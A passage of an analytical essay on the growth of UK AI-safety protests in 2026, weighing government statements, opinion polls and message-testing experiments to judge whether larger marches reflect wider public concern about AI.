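Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state and Andy Burnham's deputy, spoke to the Trades Union Congress in Brighton on the day that Foot gives for the Downing Street protest. She said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, and that she saw "huge risks to our national security and society" without the right guard-rails. She added that ministers were ready to work with other countries.

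Haigh's words are fairly good evidence that researchers had influenced the government, since the people at the forefront of developing AI work for the companies, not for PauseAI. The protest is very unlikely to have prompted her speech, because she gave it on the same day, some fifty miles from Downing Street.

Ministers were hearing about AI from many other people that month. By 12 September more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). This was before the emergency protest, but PauseAI UK and ControlAI had been lobbying MPs for much longer. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked governments for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. King Charles told AI leaders that humanity was "anxiously" seeking reassurance, according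 to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders* (2026).

Burnham made his fullest statement on 30 November, nine days after the march, in a speech that his office headlined "We need to draw a line in the sand". He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

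This was a considerable change of tone from December 2025, when a junior minister told MPs that regulators should mostly deal with AI where people use it. PauseAI had reason to welcome a prime minister who talked about losing control of self-improving systems, but the compact he outlined contains no pause. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, so the marchers who had asked for stricter regulation at home would have to wait. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had made a similar request, for an AI law and an independent regulator, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

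The speech came soon after the march, but the timing is the only direct link between them. Nine days is very little time to plan a G20 programme and a Cabinet committee, so much of the work had probably begun before the march. The marches may still have made it easier for British ministers who were already worried to say so, by showing them the kind of public support that da Rui and Fournes think politicians need. Showing this would take more evidence than the dates, such as a minister's account of the decision or a record of how many constituents wrote to their MPs that autumn.

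## What the growth says about public concern in the UK

In June 2026 PauseAI UK could count on perhaps 100 people, and in November close to 1,000 marched with it. British concern about AI did not necessarily grow at a similar rate, because the size of a crowd depends not only on how many people worry about AI but also on how much it matters to them beside their other worries, whether they support what the organisers want, and whether they will give up a Saturday to march. Polls are reasonably good at measuring worry and support for a policy, but poor at predicting turnout, which is all that a march measures directly.

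### How turnout can rise tenfold

A simple calculation shows how loosely crowds and opinion are connected:

turnout = number of adults × share who worry × share of the worried who march

The UK has roughly 55 million adults. The share who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Suppose 100 people march when 48% are worried, which is one in every 264,000 worried adults. If the share rises to 52% and the same proportion of worried adults march, the crowd grows to 108.

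If 52% of adults are worried, a march of 1,000 people requires one in every 28,600 worried adults to take part, about nine times the earlier rate. Greater worry alone could not have produced that crowd, because at the earlier rate 480% of adults would have had to be worried.

Opinion probably moved further that autumn. After the warnings in September, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But even if the share had risen to 70% by November, only about 146 people would have marched at the original rate.

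Crowds can grow even while a particular fear declines. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, cites Seismic Foundation surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The steep fall may partly reflect a change in the question, and it isn't a British figure. Still, PauseAI grew throughout its early years because of this same fear.

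Polls can hardly detect marchers. A thousand marchers would be one in every 55,000 UK adults, so a pollster who questioned 2,000 people at a time would need about 27 polls to find one.

### How many people worry

Most British adults worry about AI in some way, but the proportion depends heavily on the question. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact. Half thought the impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. Yet in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, from a year earlier, only 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy, while 20% saw it as an opportunity.

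Opinion may have become more negative between the two polls, but the questions also differ. Someone could tell King's College that they were worried about their daughter's first job without calling AI a risk to the whole economy. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, so it had no obvious interest in finding that twice as many people saw AI as a risk as saw it as an opportunity.

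The most careful British surveys come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Their surveys used panels recruited at random, whereas most commercial polls rely on people who volunteer to answer questions online. The first, *How do people feel about AI* (2023), asked about 17 uses of AI. Most people thought 11 of them were beneficial, and nine in ten approved of using AI to detect the risk of cancer. But 71% were concerned about autonomous weapons and 72% about advanced robotics such as driverless cars. In that survey, 62% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% said so when the institutes repeated the question in late 2024.

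DSIT, then the government's science and technology department, asked about more everyday problems in its annual Public Engagement Survey. The biggest worry it reported was that AI might produce wrong information.

| Who asked | When | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | October–November 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
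| Tony Blair Institute, with Ipsos | 30 May–4 June 2025 | 3,727 UK adults | AI as a risk or an opportunity for the economy | 39% risk, 20% opportunity |
| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | UK residents aged 16 and over | Concern that AI's information might be inaccurate | 74% concerned |
| King's College London, with Opinium | 16–29 April 2026 | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over | Worry about AI's economic impact | Seven in ten worried |
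| King's College London, with Deltapoll | 12–15 June 2026 | 2,055 UK adults | More risks or more benefits? | 52% risks, 34% benefits |

The last of these surveys found a small rise of four points between 2023 and 2026. If the earlier sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly three points, so the rise is probably real, though it only slightly exceeds that margin.

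Surveys published in the autumn also suggest public discontent. Ipsos (2026) announced in September that British anxiety about technology had reached a record high. The announcement previewed a large international survey, so many of the interviews probably took place before Jacob Coxon resigned. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five people were not fans of the companies. People can dislike AI companies without fearing AI, but Pull the Plug can recruit people for either reason.

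Worry doesn't stop people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week. Responsible AI UK, a research programme that worked on the June survey, reports that members of Generation Z are more likely than older people to use AI regularly, to think its risks outweigh its benefits and to limit their use. Among people of all ages who limit their use, the most common reason was privacy and security (29%), followed by preferring the way they already work (22%). Few of their reasons would lead them to join a march about superintelligence.

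In the April survey, 18% of women thought AI would be positive for humanity, compared with 30% of men (Simperl, 2026, *More fear than hope*).

### AI beside other worries

Asking people whether they worry about AI brings the subject to mind. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) avoided this by asking people to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters.

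That was two years before Coxon's posts, and the figure is surely higher now. Even 9% of adults is about five million people, roughly 5,000 times the crowd in November. Many people have always shared PauseAI UK's fear, but few have put it ahead of their mortgage, the NHS or their free time.

In June 2025 Social Change Lab, a non-profit that had studied Just Stop Oil's effect on moderate groups, described grievances about AI as "fragmented and largely under the radar". Its article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that the movement lacked an event to galvanise it. This was a fair description at the time, when PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn about 75 people, but a galvanising event came fifteen months later.

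*UK AI Compass*, a more recent poll that YouGov carried out for an organisation called Diffusion with the Minderoo Foundation, found that people who had abandoned Labour since the 2024 election were markedly more worried about AI than those who had stayed. The accompanying report, *UK Compass*, concludes that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map". This conclusion is too strong, because voters who have lost faith in the government are likely to be unhappy about many things, and the poll can't show that AI drove them away. The commissioners also write like campaigners, warning politicians of the consequences of ignoring public anger.

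### What people will support

Support for a pause depends heavily on how it is described. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. It found that 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, but only 60% wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans.

PauseAI's demand falls between these two, so a pollster could fairly describe it as either a safety test or a ban. The two questions are not quite equivalent, because the safety law covers release and the ban covers development. But a 27-point gap among the same respondents is a reason to be wary of the claim that "the public supports a pause", especially when the poll comes from people who want one.

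In the King's College survey in April, two-thirds of respondents said that AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In the poll for Diffusion, 85% wanted stronger AI safety laws. The samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but mentioning slower development probably made some difference. Neither question mentions a treaty, or what Britain should do if China refuses to sign one, which was Ben Spencer's main objection in the Westminster Hall debate.

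Worry about AI doesn't always lead to support for regulation. The AI chapter of British Social Attitudes, by the social research organisation NatCen (2025), cites American studies in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it. Support for regulation seemed to depend more on ideology than on self-interest. If British conservatives are similar, some of the 52% who see more risks than benefits would reject PauseAI's remedy, and Pull the Plug's attacks on capitalism would not win them over.

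### What moves people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran an experiment to test which harms from AI turn worry into action. According to the LessWrong essay, 3,467 British adults were randomly assigned to read about various harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The Lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

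Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the most effective message, so it compares the harms with each other rather than measuring the percentage of people who would act.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already happening and when it threatened someone they felt responsible for. A data centre that takes water from a farmer during a drought fits all three findings very well.

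According to the Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which also backed Just Stop Oil. These connections might lead a sceptic to suspect bias in the Lab's finding that environmental harms were the most powerful message. Random assignment and the registered plan protect well against that kind of bias, though the choice of texts could still have affected the result.

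*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, had also found that extinction was the weakest message, performing worst in every demographic group. Unlike the later study, it found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

The Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, Transformer reported. The Contentious Politics of AI Network went further, writing that AI warfare causes the most concern and is "therefore the most likely" to prompt protest. The Lab's finding is good evidence that people fear these weapons, but much weaker evidence that they will protest against them. In surveys, people often put job losses near the top of their worries about AI, but in the Lab's experiment jobs came well behind the environment as a reason to act. There could be a similar gap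 between fear of autonomous weapons and protest against them, since few people in Britain know anyone whom an autonomous drone is likely to attack, and it is hard to know where to protest.

More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the experiment. If UK adults signed at the same rate, that would be about 14 million people. Petitions do far worse outside experiments, because participants have just read about the problem and have the form on the screen, whereas somebody has to bring the petition to the public's attention. Even the successful Devon petition against data centres had only about 36,000 signatures by late September.

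These experiments seem to conflict with the tens of thousands of sign-ups that a warning about extinction brought PauseAI UK in September. This is partly because experiments measure how the average person responds, whereas a small movement needs only a very unusual minority. Twenty thousand people are 0.04% of adults. A message could attract enough of them to fill every local group in the country but have no effect on anyone else, and an experiment on 3,467 people would not detect the difference.

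Coxon's warning also had several of the qualities that the Lab found effective. He named companies to be angry with and gave a date within the decade, both of which the standard message about extinction may lack. So the autumn's growth doesn't refute the experiments, but it weakens the essay's advice to stop using extinction to mobilise the public. The essay relied partly on February's crowd of 300, and the November march was larger. Its advice suits a campaign that needs to win over millions of voters better than one looking for its first 10,000 volunteers.

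The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, who had worried that the other group's message would be a distraction.

### What people think after hearing the evidence

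Most poll respondents have thought about the question for a few seconds, whereas a citizens' assembly is meant to find out what they would think after several days. That is why Pull the Plug wanted marchers in December to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI.

Britain has tried smaller exercises of this kind. In 2019 researchers convened two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in total. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations much more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll question about whether people trust AI would not have shown this difference.

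An event at the University of Edinburgh in spring 2026 brought together 99 people for a day, and their recommendations included a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The university calls the event a "stakeholder assembly", meaning that participants were people with an interest in the subject, not members of the public chosen by lot. Its conclusions are useful as expert advice but are not evidence of what the public would decide.

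New information can move opinion in either direction. In King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, researchers gave workers expert commentary on the effects of AI. Sceptical workers became more supportive of using AI in government after reading about benefits such as greater accuracy, and the change was still visible days later. Whoever chooses an assembly's experts therefore has a lot of influence over its conclusions.

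### Who comes, and how many march for other causes

The evidence about who attends is mostly anecdotal. At King's Cross in February, Transformer's reporter met artists as well as people from academia, technology and policy, the fields from which AI safety usually recruits. Huck described the wider movement as ranging from "scientists to artists, housing campaigners to schoolchildren", although the activist it portrays most closely, Laiba Rehman, is a student who once hoped to cure death. Joseph Miller says many of PauseAI UK's members are new to campaigning.

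Reporters tend to approach people with good placards, so their interviews can't be used to estimate protesters' average age or the share who are protesting for the first time. Academics who surveyed Extinction Rebellion's London protesters in 2019 found that most were highly educated and middle class, and that many had little experience of protest. People on the AI marches may well be similar, given where the organisers recruit.

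All of these crowds are tiny by the standards of London protests. The Metropolitan Police estimated that 300,000 people marched for a ceasefire in Gaza on 11 November 2023, and that between 110,000 and 150,000 attended a rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson in September 2025. PauseAI UK's November march was at most a hundredth of the size of the Robinson rally.

The farmers' protest of November 2024 is a more useful comparison. About 13,000 people, by the police estimate, came to Westminster to oppose inheritance tax on farms. Fewer than half a million people work in British agriculture, so if all the protesters worked on farms, nearly 3% of the workforce attended. The tax threatened a small group with a large and definite loss, which was enough to draw a crowd 13 times the size of PauseAI's. In December 2025 the government raised the threshold for the tax from £1 million to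 £2.5 million. Seven in ten people say they are worried about AI's effect on the economy, but hardly any know what they personally stand to lose or when.

### Wide concern or a few good organisers?

Some campaigners see the marches as a small, visible part of much wider public concern. Polls partly support this view, since tens of millions of people think AI brings more risks than benefits and large majorities want tougher rules. According to *UK Compass*, people who support regulation are more politically active than others. The marches are also only part of the protest activity. On the weekend of the February march, Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations around the country against data centres, and the London figures don't include those protesters.

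Another view is that the marches mainly reflect the work of a few skilled people. Miller blamed the small size of one protest on having been busy. A petition to Parliament for a binding citizens' assembly on AI, which Pull the Plug now demands, had 85 signatures when it closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. The public was already worried about AI. Five months later, after Atkinson and Lurken had set up an organisation and found partners, several hundred people marched in support of the same idea.

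September's events allow a rough test of these two accounts. PauseAI UK gained more supporters in about ten days after Coxon's posts than in the previous three years, although its staff and message had not changed. This suggests that organisers were not all that mattered. But no more than about one in 20 of these new supporters marched in November, so organisers were still needed despite the alarm.

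The growth of the marches is therefore poor evidence that many more British people worry about AI than before, and much better evidence that a campaign can now reach people who were already worried. Random-sample surveys are a better guide for ministers to how widespread the concern is, especially if they mention the costs of regulation. The marches are more useful for showing ministers which worried people are organised enough to keep writing to their MPs when AI is out of the news.
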